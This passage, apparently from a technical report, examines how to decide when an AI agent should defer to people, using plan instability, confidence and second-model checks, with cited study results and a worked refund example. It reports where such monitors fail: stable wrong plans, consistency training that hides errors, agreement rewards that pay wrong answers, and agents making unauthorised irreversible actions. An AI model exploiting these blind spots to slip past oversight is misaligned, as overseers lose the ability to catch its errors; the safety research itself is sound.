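Del and colleagues found the opposite on single questions, where both signals were informative. They didn't fit any weights and simply averaged the two:

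$$\text{combined score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{share of answers that agree}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{average stated confidence}).$$

With just two answers per question, the combined score beat either signal with eight:

| Subject | Agreement, eight answers | Stated confidence, eight answers | Combined, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Other science and technology | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
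| Humanities | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

One likely reason is that two answers either match or don't, so agreement alone sorts the questions into only two groups. Stated confidence can rank the questions within each group. In the combined score, a mismatch lowers the score as much as a 50-point drop in stated confidence, so a model that states high confidence in both of its conflicting answers still gets a fairly low score. Wang and Zhang also found that methods combining several signals performed well in most of their tests on single questions.

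It is still unclear whether this works for agents. Ma and colleagues' agents gave much more useful confidence ratings than Mehta's, but the researchers didn't test combining confidence with instability. The subscription company could try a smaller version on past requests, with one run on the original wording, one on a rewording, and a confidence rating after each. Two runs are too few to measure plan instability, but if the combined score ranks failures about as well as all twelve runs do, the company can skip the other ten.

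## Stable plans that are wrong and unstable plans that are fine

A deferral rule based on instability can miss failures and hold back good plans for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

### A false belief that survives rewording

Mehta sorted the 200 research questions by how many different action sequences each agent used in ten runs of the same prompt. One or two sequences counted as consistent, and four or more as inconsistent. The table leaves out questions with exactly three. "Right" means the agent's most common answer was correct.

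| Share of tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 67.5% | 61.5% | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Consistent and wrong | 10.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| Inconsistent and right | 10.5% | 7.5% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Inconsistent and wrong | 5.5% | 7.0% | 19.0% | 14.0% |

Agents were consistent but wrong on 5.5% to 10% of all tasks. These tasks accounted for 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. The lower share makes Llama's stable plans look safer than they are. Llama was rarely consistent, and when it was, it was wrong on 18% of tasks, compared with 13% for Claude. Consistent errors also help explain why taking the most common of three answers raised accuracy by at most two percentage points.

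Paraphrasing a request can't expose an error caused by a false belief that the agent holds under every wording. Suppose a company allows refunds for 30 days but the agent believes the limit is 60. The agent will pay out after 45 days however the customer words the request, so plan instability is zero. Pasting the text of the refund policy into the prompt might be a better test. This doesn't change the correct plan, so if the agent's plan changes, it was probably relying on something other than the policy.

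*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides some evidence from single questions. Students on a computer science course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers to each question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every student who tested the question. But typically only two or three students tested each question, and they probably varied the instructions more than the question itself.

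Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's default answer. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is low almost by definition because the answers don't vary. The probability a model assigned to its own answer being true did somewhat better, at 0.53 to 0.75, so confidence may be most useful when agreement between samples fails to reveal an error.

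Agents that always fail a task may fail it differently each time. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) measured how closely agents kept to the tool use typical of successful runs. This adherence varied least on tasks that a model always solved, more on tasks it never solved, and most on tasks it solved only sometimes. A strict threshold on this variation would therefore catch some persistent failures, but it would also defer more good plans.

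### A second model or an outside check

A second model may not make the same errors as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They trained a classifier on the second model's internal activations as it processed the first model's answer. Adding this classifier raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.825 to 0.879.

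Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) estimated uncertainty using only the text of models' answers in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They measured how far a model's answers were from other models' answers, then subtracted how far that model's answers were from each other. Plan instability uses the same subtraction but compares wordings instead of models. Two answers from each of five small models identified errors better than ten answers from one model, and the comparison between models was most informative when a model's own answers agreed with each other.

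Other results are much less encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Multiple-choice questions have fewer possible wrong answers than open questions, which may partly explain the difference from the Qwen and Llama result. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the overlap may be greater among today's best models.

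If the company does use a second model, its accuracy probably matters more than who made it. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund, two models that are both wrong always agree. The formula given earlier for two correlated steps also gives the chance that both are wrong, which is 4.2% if each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this chance to 3.3%, while halving the second model's error rate instead reduces it to 2.9%.

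Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used classifiers to read 15 open models' judgements from their activations. With one type of classifier, they found the first of those two correlations for pairs of models from the same family and the second for pairs from different families. Pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Disagreement between the two models in a pair exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

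A second model also won't help if it reads the same outdated policy page. For the refund limit, the company needs a few lines of code that compare the purchase date with the current policy. Where no such check exists, a person can review a random sample of stable plans. If those plans were wrong as often as Claude's were on the research questions, a sample of 100 would contain about 13 errors. Repeated errors are easier to fix than scattered ones, since correcting one policy page might prevent hundreds of bad refunds.

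### Environments with little choice

Plans can also be stable because the environment leaves the agent little to decide, as in WebShop, where shopping follows a fixed routine. The three models Ma and colleagues tested there succeeded in only 40% to 44% of runs. On some tasks, consistency was high even though all ten runs failed.

The rank correlation between consistency and success rate was only 0.25 to 0.40, compared with 0.80 to 0.83 on the household tasks in ALFWorld. A measure that compared only which types of action each run used had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for all three models, presumably because every run used the same types.

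A company can recognise this problem in its own data if nearly all plans for a type of request are stable, whether they succeed or fail. Refunds could easily be like this, since every plan is to look up the order, check the policy and pay. Comparing the sequence of steps then reveals almost nothing about whether a plan will succeed, which is another reason to compare amounts and account numbers.

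It can also correct for agreement that would happen by chance. If two runs agree with probability $S$ at some step, and random choices would agree with probability $c$, the corrected agreement is

$$\frac{S-c}{1-c}.$$

After correcting for chance, an agreement of 0.80 becomes 0.60 when there are two equally likely options and 0.78 when there are ten. This correction makes steps with different numbers of options easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether the agent chose the right product. A separate check has to compare the product's size, colour and price with the customer's request before the agent buys it.

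### Several good routes

Deferring every inconsistent task would waste a lot of people's time. In Mehta's table, this rule would defer 52% of Llama's tasks, and Llama's most common answer was right on nearly three-quarters of those. It would defer only 16% of Claude's tasks, but Claude's most common answer was right on about two-thirds of those too. Gemini was the only model that got more of its inconsistent tasks wrong than right.

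These figures come from repeated prompts, but robots' successful runs can also vary when their inputs are altered. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that changing the camera made successful runs vary more in duration, smoothness and gripper movement for every model tested. This isn't a pure test of instability, because a robot that sees a different image may have good reason to move differently. Some changes reduced variation. In one set of tasks, altered lighting made gripper movement in successful runs 28% less varied for one model and 21% less varied for another.

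Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, asked whether an agent works in a similar way on different tasks. They used 9,191 rollouts from six coding agents and proceeded as follows:

1. Describe each rollout with 12 numbers, such as its length, how often it hit errors, and the share of steps spent editing files.
2. Train a model to predict success from these numbers.
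3. Calculate how much each number contributed to each prediction.
4. Average the similarity of these contributions over all pairs of an agent's rollouts, so that a score of 1 means that the same features mattered in the same proportions every time.

GPT-4o solved 25% of its tasks and scored 0.81. An agent based on Llama 405B solved 26% and scored 0.07. The Llama agent averaged 0.35 on repeated attempts at the same task, so it was more repeatable within a task than across tasks. Different bugs may need different approaches, so this variation across tasks isn't plan instability. The difference between the agents suggests that an operator shouldn't judge one agent by how much another usually varies.

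The size of the gap is less certain. GPT-4o had only 116 rollouts, and the Llama agents all used the same surrounding software, which may have shaped their behaviour. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 numbers directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, with no clear divide between the Llama agents and the rest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored lower on repeated attempts at the same task (0.56) than across all its rollouts (0.77). That is odd if the score simply measures how similarly an agent works, though the repeated tasks may have been unusual.

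### Finding out why a plan varies

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of unreliability: randomness during a run, ambiguous instructions, and differences in strategy. The agents operated a desktop computer by clicking and typing. One agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

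Reducing randomness gave mixed results. With a temperature of zero and processing designed to give identical outputs for identical inputs, two small models solved more tasks in all three of their runs. A third, Qwen, fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. Making Qwen also follow the same written plan on every run brought it back to 21.9%. A fixed plan may make an agent look more stable, but the agent will repeat any mistake in the plan.

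The researchers then tested three larger models. The table shows the share of tasks that each solved in all three runs.

| Model | Original tasks | Cosmetic changes to the environment | Clearer instructions | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 63.4% |

The cosmetic changes are the only perturbations here that should leave the right plan the same. Their column combines one run in the original environment with two in altered ones, while the other columns cover repeated runs under the same conditions. The drop was statistically significant only for Claude, and the study compared results rather than plans.

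Clarification helped much more. In the last column, a simulated user explained what had gone wrong after a failure, and the agent could retry up to five times. Retrying without an explanation also helped, but less, raising the share for Kimi to 49.6%. Real customers would probably help less than these figures suggest, because the researchers used the grading scripts to write the clearer instructions, and the simulated user also had information from the grading.

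Stabilising the strategy had less predictable effects. The researchers gave each agent a plan based on its earlier successes and failures, then revised it once. Starting from the clearer instructions, GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, while Claude fell from 67.3% to 66.2%.

The subscription company could find out why the agent's plans differ by asking the customer what "end my plan" means. If the plans agree after the customer explains, ambiguity was the problem and asking was the right form of deferral. If they still differ, the company can compare their results, and plans with little regret between them don't need a person's attention.

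### Difficulty as a hidden cause

A hard question can make an agent try more routes and fail more often, so instability may partly be a sign of difficulty. Mehta grouped the questions by the four models' average success rate into 132 easy (at least 80%), 32 medium and 36 hard (below 40%). The table shows the success rate on consistent tasks minus the rate on inconsistent tasks, in percentage points.

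| Questions | Claude | GPT-5 | Llama | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +26.1 | +32.8 | +17.6 | +45.3 |
| Easy | −0.5 | +6.8 | +11.2 | +16.5 |
| Medium | +6.4 | +15.0 | +6.7 | +34.3 |
| Hard | −5.8 | +8.9 | −5.6 | −4.2 |
| Hard, with looser answer matching | +9.7 | +16.1 | +8.9 | +11.5 |

The gap is smaller within each difficulty level than overall for every model, so difficulty explains a good part of it. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and almost zero for Claude. But the difficulty ratings came from the same runs, including those of the model being tested. Grouping questions by difficulty therefore partly groups them by the result that instability is supposed to predict, which may make instability look less useful than it is.

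On hard questions, three of the four models did worse when they were consistent. Much of this came from the grading. Models acted consistently in 61 pairings of a model with a hard question, and the original grading marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 answers were right but written differently from the answer key, such as "Kelly Osbourne" instead of "Kelly Lee Osbourne". When Mehta accepted any answer whose words overlapped enough with the key, consistent tasks had the higher success rate for all four models. The groups are small, though, with only nine consistent hard questions for Llama, and a single person decided which answers were wrong.

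Even after this correction, about 36 of the 61 consistent results (roughly 60%) were wrong. A stable plan on a hard question is a better sign than an unstable one, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right. The company can't calculate the difficulty of a new request this way, but it can look up how often the agent succeeds on that type of request. If the agent usually gets disputed charges wrong, it should defer on them even when its plan is stable.

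### Training for consistency

Training an agent to be more consistent could make it harder to supervise. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks, and its plans are unstable on 12 of those 20. A rule that defers unstable plans catches 12 failures and misses 8. After training, the agent fails 18 tasks, but its plans are unstable on only 3 of those, so the rule misses 15 failures, nearly twice as many as before.

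There is direct evidence for this concern from single questions. One training method, which *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes, samples several answers and rewards those that match the most common one:

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(y) = y_{\text{majority}}].$$

When a model is rewarded for agreement among its samples, the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small Qwen model trained this way gave 0 as its final answer to a chemistry question and a physics question, although its written reasoning had reached the right answer each time. It received the full reward because all the samples agreed.

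*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen on individual questions. When two answers start out almost equally likely, chance in the first few groups of samples decides which one takes the lead. Training then reinforces the leader until it crowds out the other. In one simulated example, the answer that began in second place won 30% of the time. On hard questions, the winner is often wrong. The researchers treated a question as settled once an answer reached 95% probability. When they continued training on 1,792 settled questions, the leading answer never changed. A model that alternated between two answers before training would have looked unstable, and a deferral rule could have flagged it, but after training it gives one answer almost every time.

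Training on paraphrases can fail in the same way. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained only to give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question about a medical image. It learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. The researchers avoided this by also training it on the correct answers.

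Gorbett and colleagues found a milder version when they looked for contradictions, such as accepting both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". With classifiers trained on only one claim from each pair, this check caught 20% to 98% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the dataset. The range was 5% to 77% with classifiers trained on both claims, which more often got the whole pair backwards and so were wrong but consistent.

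Consistency training can also make models more accurate. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), rewarding a model for giving similar answers to paraphrased questions raised its accuracy on trivia from 42.0% to 51.5% without using the correct answers. The researchers suggest that accuracy rose because invented answers rarely recur when a question is reworded. They acknowledge that some answers become consistently wrong, but they prefer this to unpredictable errors. Consistent errors are worse for a deferral rule based on sensitivity, because it can catch errors only when the answers vary.

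The training method also matters. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that accuracy fell sharply under majority-vote training but held steady with a method that also used rephrased questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority votes can sometimes replace verified answers, because errors on different questions can cancel out during training. Neither result shows whether the remaining errors can still be detected.

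For agents, the loss of the signal is still a conjecture. The closest case is *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026), which trains agents to choose equivalent actions after their tools are renamed. That should prevent real failures when a company updates its software, but it also makes renaming tools a less useful way to find unstable plans. Even training on verified answers could weaken the signal. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that such training can sharply narrow a model's range of outputs, and that models with more narrowing tended to be worse calibrated.

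Each time the company updates its agent, it can test the conjecture by rerunning past requests with known results and counting how many failures have stable plans. If it trains the agent itself, it should keep some types of perturbation out of the training data and use them only for this test.

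## Setting the threshold and deciding what deferral does

A company should defer a request when letting the agent act would cost more, on average, than passing the request to a reviewer. If $p$ is the agent's chance of failure and $L$ is the cost of a failure, acting costs $pL$ on average. A review costs $R$, and a reviewer who gets the request wrong with probability $q$ adds an average of $qL$. The company should therefore defer when

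$$pL > R + qL, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{R}{L} + q.$$

Suppose a failure costs 10, a review costs 2, and the reviewer errs 5% of the time. The threshold is then $2/10 + 0.05$, or 25%. The subscription company has 200 past tasks with known results, which it sorts by plan instability:

| Plan instability | Tasks | Failures | Failure rate | Average cost if the agent acts | Average cost if deferred |
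|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 | 12 | 10% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Middle | 50 | 15 | 30% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| High | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The middle and high groups are above the threshold, and deferring both gives the lowest total:

| Groups deferred | Cost of the agent's failures | Cost of deferral | Total | Task coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 0 | 450 | 100% |
| High | 270 | 75 | 345 | 85% |
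| High and middle | 120 | 200 | 320 | 60% |
| All | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0% |

The saving comes from deferring the tasks that are more likely to fail. If the company deferred 80 tasks at random, the total would be about 470, which is worse than never deferring, because the average task has only a 22.5% chance of failure.

The decision about the middle group is close. With 12 failures instead of 15, letting the agent act would cost less than deferring (120 versus 125). Fifty tasks are too few to be sure, since 15 failures are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 19% to 44%. The decisions for the other two groups are clearer, with plausible failure rates of 6% to 17% and 42% to 75%.

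All of this requires labelled outcomes, because the company must calibrate the instability score, for example with the recalibration methods described earlier, before comparing it with the 25% threshold. The company should also check its cutoffs on fresh tasks and recalibrate whenever it changes the agent.

The threshold is lower when failures cost more. If a failure costs 100, the threshold falls to 7%, and even the low group should go to the reviewer. If a failure costs 4, the threshold rises to 55%, and only the high group should go. If a failure costs no more than the review, deferral is never worthwhile, so there is no reason to measure instability.

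### How good the reviewer is

With a perfect reviewer, $q$ is zero and the threshold is the cost of review divided by the cost of failure. This is Chow's rule, introduced in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. In its usual setting, described in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and declining costs something in between. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that this implicitly assumes a second decision-maker who is always right. In the example, Chow's rule would put the threshold at 20%, so the company would defer a task with a 22% chance of failure even though the reviewer's own errors make review cost more than it saves.

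Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold a case falls on, not its exact probability, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. Three rough groups can therefore be enough for a company with a single threshold. If failure is worse for some requests than others, the threshold varies too, and the company needs finer estimates.

Reviewers also find some tasks harder than others. If the reviewer errs on 15% of the middle group, the threshold for that group rises to 35% and the agent should keep those tasks. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, argue that a model should adapt to the particular expert behind it. Their approach, known as *learning to defer*, trains the model to predict and to defer at the same time. If $r(x)$ is 1 when the model defers on case $x$ and 0 when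 it answers, the aim is to minimise the average of

$$(1 - r(x))\,\ell_{\text{model}}(x) + r(x)\,\bigl(\ell_{\text{expert}}(x) + c_{\text{ask}}\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss from a wrong answer and $c_{\text{ask}}$ is the cost of asking. The best policy defers where the expert's advantage exceeds that cost, which may not be where the model is least certain. A confusing request can be just as confusing for a person. Learning this requires a record of the reviewer's decisions as well as the agent's, and many companies won't have one for their first few hundred requests.

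A reviewer can also spoil a plan that would have worked. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, distinguish the recovery rate $r$, the share of failing tasks that an intervention rescues, from the disruption rate $d$, the share of successful tasks that it ruins. With a baseline failure rate $p$, the success rate changes by $pr - (1-p)d$, so intervening helps only if

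$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

A reviewer who errs 5% of the time whatever the agent planned has $r = 0.95$ and $d = 0.05$. The threshold is then 5%, which matches the cost rule when reviews are free.

The interventions Vasudev and colleagues tested were much less effective than such a reviewer. A small model predicted whether the agent would fail. When it predicted a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action so it could retry, or added a warning. The predictor's AUROC was 0.94, yet on research questions the interventions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to about 38% or less. On household tasks, a pilot with Qwen-3-8B gave a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%, which puts the threshold at a failure rate of 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time, and in the full test the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points.

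Neither a retry nor a warning gives the agent new information or ability, which may be why accurate predictions helped so little. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating both rates before deployment with a pilot of about 50 tasks. That is enough to detect a severe problem, but if the agent succeeds on only five of the 50 tasks, the estimate of the disruption rate will be rough.

### Thresholds from a budget or a guarantee

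Many companies can't estimate what a failure costs but know how many requests their staff can handle. If people can review 15% of requests, the company defers the 15% with the highest instability. In the example, these are the 30 tasks in the high group, and the total cost is 345. With more staff, the company could also review tasks in the middle group, but each of those reviews would save only 0.5.

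When an agent is checked at every step, a threshold that flags few steps can still hand over most long tasks. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied small models that operate a desktop computer and hand over to Claude Opus 5 when they seem likely to fail. One check happens at the start of a task and another after each action. If 30% of tasks are to be handed over in total, and the first check hands over 10%, the second must hand over $(0.30-0.10)/(1-0.10)$, or 22%, of the rest. They set the second check's threshold using the highest score in each past rollout, because one high score is enough to trigger a handover. If they had flagged the top 5% of individual steps instead, and scores were independent, a 20-step task would have had a 64% chance of being handed over.

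The warning signal compares the small model's internal activations with those from its past successes and failures, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to rewording or repetition. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model, the system completed 73.7% of tasks, compared with 72.9% for Opus 5 alone, and cost 19% less. Across four small models, it did 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points better than handing over the same share of tasks at random.

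A budget controls the workload but not the failure rate. On a day with many difficult requests, the company must either exceed its budget or let the agent act on tasks it would normally defer.

*Conformal risk control* starts from a limit on failures instead. It extends conformal prediction, described earlier, from sets of answers to other kinds of loss. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to agents that operate a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each proposed action, and the agent carries out those that score no higher than a cutoff $\tau$. Given $n$ past cases, the method chooses the highest cutoff for which

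$$\frac{F(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha,$$

where $F(\tau)$ is the number of past failures at or below the cutoff and $\alpha$ is the limit. The extra 1 treats the new case as a possible failure.

Plan instability could replace the risk score. The rate is $13/201$, or 6.5%, if the agent handles only the low group, and $28/201$, or 13.9%, if it also handles the middle group. A 10% limit therefore lets the agent handle only the low group, and a 5% limit requires it to defer everything.

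The guarantee limits the average share of harmful actions among all actions, including held-back ones, which the formula counts as harmless. The share among autonomous actions alone can therefore exceed the limit, although Feng and colleagues describe a 1% limit as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. In the example, a 7% limit would let the agent handle the low group, where it fails on 10% of the tasks it takes on.

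The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new request could swap places with any past one without changing the probabilities. A new tariff or an updated model breaks this assumption. Feng and colleagues suggest reweighting past cases when the mix of apps changes. That corrects for a rise in banking tasks, for example, but not for a redesign that makes the banking app harder to use.

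Even when the assumption holds, an average can hide the failures that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) considers an agent that pays invoices. Its overall error rate can stay within the limit while the error rate for the recipient's account number exceeds it, so the paper calibrates each type of field separately. The subscription company could calibrate refunds separately from address changes, but it would then need enough data for each type. A 1% limit requires at least 99 past cases of each type, even if none of them failed.

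Guarantees for individual steps also weaken as the number of steps grows. Lin and colleagues note that, without a model of how errors at different steps are related, an error limit of $\alpha$ at each of $T$ steps guarantees only a limit of $T\alpha$ for the whole task. With a 1% limit and 20 steps, that is 20%, so it is better to calibrate on the results of whole requests.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, use a bound on the failure rate among the actions that the agent actually carries out, which is closer to what most operators want to know. If the agent handled $n$ past cases and failed on $F$ of them, and the company is choosing among $K$ cutoffs fixed in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true failure rate is at most

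$$\frac{F}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With three cutoffs and 90% confidence, the low group's observed rate of 10% gives an upper bound of 22%, just under the 25% threshold. Shrinking the gap between the observed rate and the bound from 12 points to 2 would take about 4,250 tasks. The cases must also be independent, so Zhang and colleagues use only one action from each rollout.

### Choosing between asking, handing over and stopping

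The cost rule extends to several kinds of deferral. For each one, the company adds the cost of the response to the expected cost of the failures that would remain, then picks the one with the lowest total. Suppose a middle-group request has a 30% chance of failure, and asking the customer a question costs 0.5. If the request is ambiguous and the answer would cut the chance of failure to 10%, asking costs 1.5 in total, compared with 2.5 for a review and 3 for letting the agent act. If the agent understands the request but can't carry it out, the answer doesn't change the chance of failure, and asking costs 3.5 in total, more than either alternative.

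Plan instability measures how much the agent's plans change, but the pattern of changes may also suggest why:

| Likely cause | Pattern in the test runs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is ambiguous | Plans agree within each wording but differ between wordings | Ask the customer |
| The agent lacks the ability | Plans differ even between runs of the same wording, and the agent often fails this type of task | Hand over to a person or a stronger model |
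| A fact is missing | Plans depend on something the agent hasn't looked up | Look it up, then compare plans again |
| The next step is irreversible | Any of the above, just before a payment or deletion | Stop until the cause is resolved or someone approves |

These patterns are plausible starting points, but the company would have to check them against past requests. The agent can also interpret the same wording in two ways on different runs, which would look like a lack of ability.

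Lin and colleagues caution against asking users for facts they may not know. A customer can explain what "end my plan" means but probably can't say which refund policy applies. Lin and colleagues also argue that a threshold on risk alone can fail for agents, because two requests may have the same chance of failure when one needs only a quick question and, in the other, the agent has already closed the account and no response will help much.

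Zhang and colleagues test this kind of matching in a simulation. Before each tool call, their system multiplies the estimated chance of failure by the harm it would cause. It then chooses whether to allow the call, verify it, try it in a sandbox, or get human approval. It can use a sandbox only for reversible changes and seek approval only for serious irreversible ones. It can also ask for clarification, but the main experiment left that option out.

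In simulated tasks of 20 actions each, 7.0% of tasks had a harmful side effect, compared with 14.8% under a rule that had the same responses and computing budget but ranked actions by uncertainty alone, and 15.5% when verification was the only response available. A simpler rule that ranked actions by probability times harm did slightly better, at 5.8%, but sent 12.6% of actions for approval instead of 8.7%. The simulation assumes how well each response works (for example, that approval removes 96% of failures), so the results compare the rules under those assumptions and don't predict how much harm the rules would prevent in practice.

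### Two deferral systems for agents

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) tested handovers from a cheap model to a stronger, more expensive one. The cheap model proposes each action, and the software calculates the model's uncertainty from its token probabilities. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the stronger model chooses that one action, and then the cheap model takes over again. The researchers set the threshold to fit a handover budget, choosing the value that would have led to about five handovers per task on 100 calibration tasks.

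The table shows results on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, with Qwen3-80B as the cheap model and GPT-5.2 as the expensive one:

| System | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Handovers at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Handovers at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

Handing about 15% of steps to the expensive model matched its performance for roughly a third of the price. But handing over steps at random produced 8.7 of the 12.5 points of improvement over the cheap model, and the remaining 3.8 points are not much larger than the margin of error. Most of the benefit in this pairing came from having a better model make some of the decisions, rather than from choosing which ones.

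In ALFWorld, the handovers also tended to come late, because the cheap model became more uncertain as it got deeper into a failing attempt. A late handover does little harm when an agent is searching cupboards for a saltshaker, but an agent handling refunds may already have sent one. Piatrashyn and colleagues also note that they set the threshold on tasks the cheap model did alone, and that once the expensive model starts to intervene, the later steps and their uncertainty scores change. The effect was small in their tests, and recalibrating with handovers switched on should remove it.

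Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, published in October 2026, trained a controller called SURE-Act to choose between four kinds of action: ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. They built the training data as follows:

1. Save the state of the environment at a point where the agent has to decide what to do.
2. Make a copy for each kind of action available there.
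3. Force the agent to take that kind of action for one turn, then let it finish the task normally.
4. Score the result by whether the task succeeded, minus penalties for the cost of the interaction and for irreversible actions without authorisation.

This produced 3,115 outcomes from 1,036 decision points. These data show what would have happened if the agent had asked, as well as what happened after the action it took, which is all that ordinary logs record.

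The controller raised the average benchmark score on unseen types of task by 0.058 for Qwen3-4B, 0.022 for Qwen3-8B and 0.025 for Qwen3-14B. The first two gains could be due to the choice of tasks. The controller helped only when it intervened sparingly. In one comparison, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the score by 0.071. When a rule permanently returned control to the agent after the controller made the same choice three times in a row, the controller intervened at 23% of decision points and raised the score by 0.034.

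Unauthorised irreversible actions became more common in every evaluation for which Liu and colleagues report them, so the higher scores don't mean the agent was safer. A rule that chose actions by self-consistency (agreement between repeated samples) did slightly worse than always taking the single kind of action that worked best. This result concerns variation between repeated runs rather than rewording, but it fits the cost rule, because disagreement can show that something is wrong without showing which response would help.

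The training labels were unstable. When the researchers repeated the labelling three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. A company that copies its environment to compare responses should therefore run each response several times.

### When to test and where to spend runs

The simplest time to test for instability is just before the first consequential step. The company lets the agent look up whatever it needs, then pauses it and compares plans. If the plans depend on how the environment responds, the company uses a copy of the environment for the comparison. Lin and colleagues point out that waiting may provide more evidence about whether the agent needs help, but also brings the agent closer to an irreversible mistake. The test should therefore come after lookups but before any payment.

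The calculation should also include the cost of the test. In the example, the best deferral rule saves 130 over 200 tasks, or 0.65 per task. The test takes twelve runs, eleven more than the agent would otherwise need, so it is worthwhile only if each extra run costs less than about 0.06. If a failure costs 10 dollars, that would be about six cents per run.

Running every step many times can also waste tokens and sometimes lower the success rate. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had an agent sample several candidate actions at each step from an identical prompt and take the most common one. On one web benchmark, going from one sample to ten raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2% but used nearly ten times as many tokens. On another, with longer tasks, going from one sample to twenty lowered the success rate from 22.6% to 15.1%.

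In one study, calling a separate judge only at steps where the samples disagreed worked better than calling it at every step, which sometimes overturned a correct consensus. The selective method improved on majority voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens than sampling heavily at every step.

The stakes of an action can determine how many runs to sample before deciding whether to defer. Reading a record needs no test. A small, reversible credit might get one run on the original wording and one on a rewording, with more runs only if the plans differ. A large refund or a deletion could get all twelve runs. This avoids most of the computation, but two matching plans are weak evidence of stability, so the company should consider this when setting the boundary between small and large refunds.

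It could also save money by repeating only the last decision instead of the whole task. If a task takes 20 steps, twelve full runs take 240 steps, while one full run and eleven more attempts at the final step take 31. But if the agent opened the wrong customer's account at step 3, every repeat starts from the same mistake. Resampling only the next action also predicted failure poorly in the airline test by Bouchard and Chauhan described earlier. The full runs seem worth the money for the most expensive mistakes.

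### Why the rule belongs outside the agent

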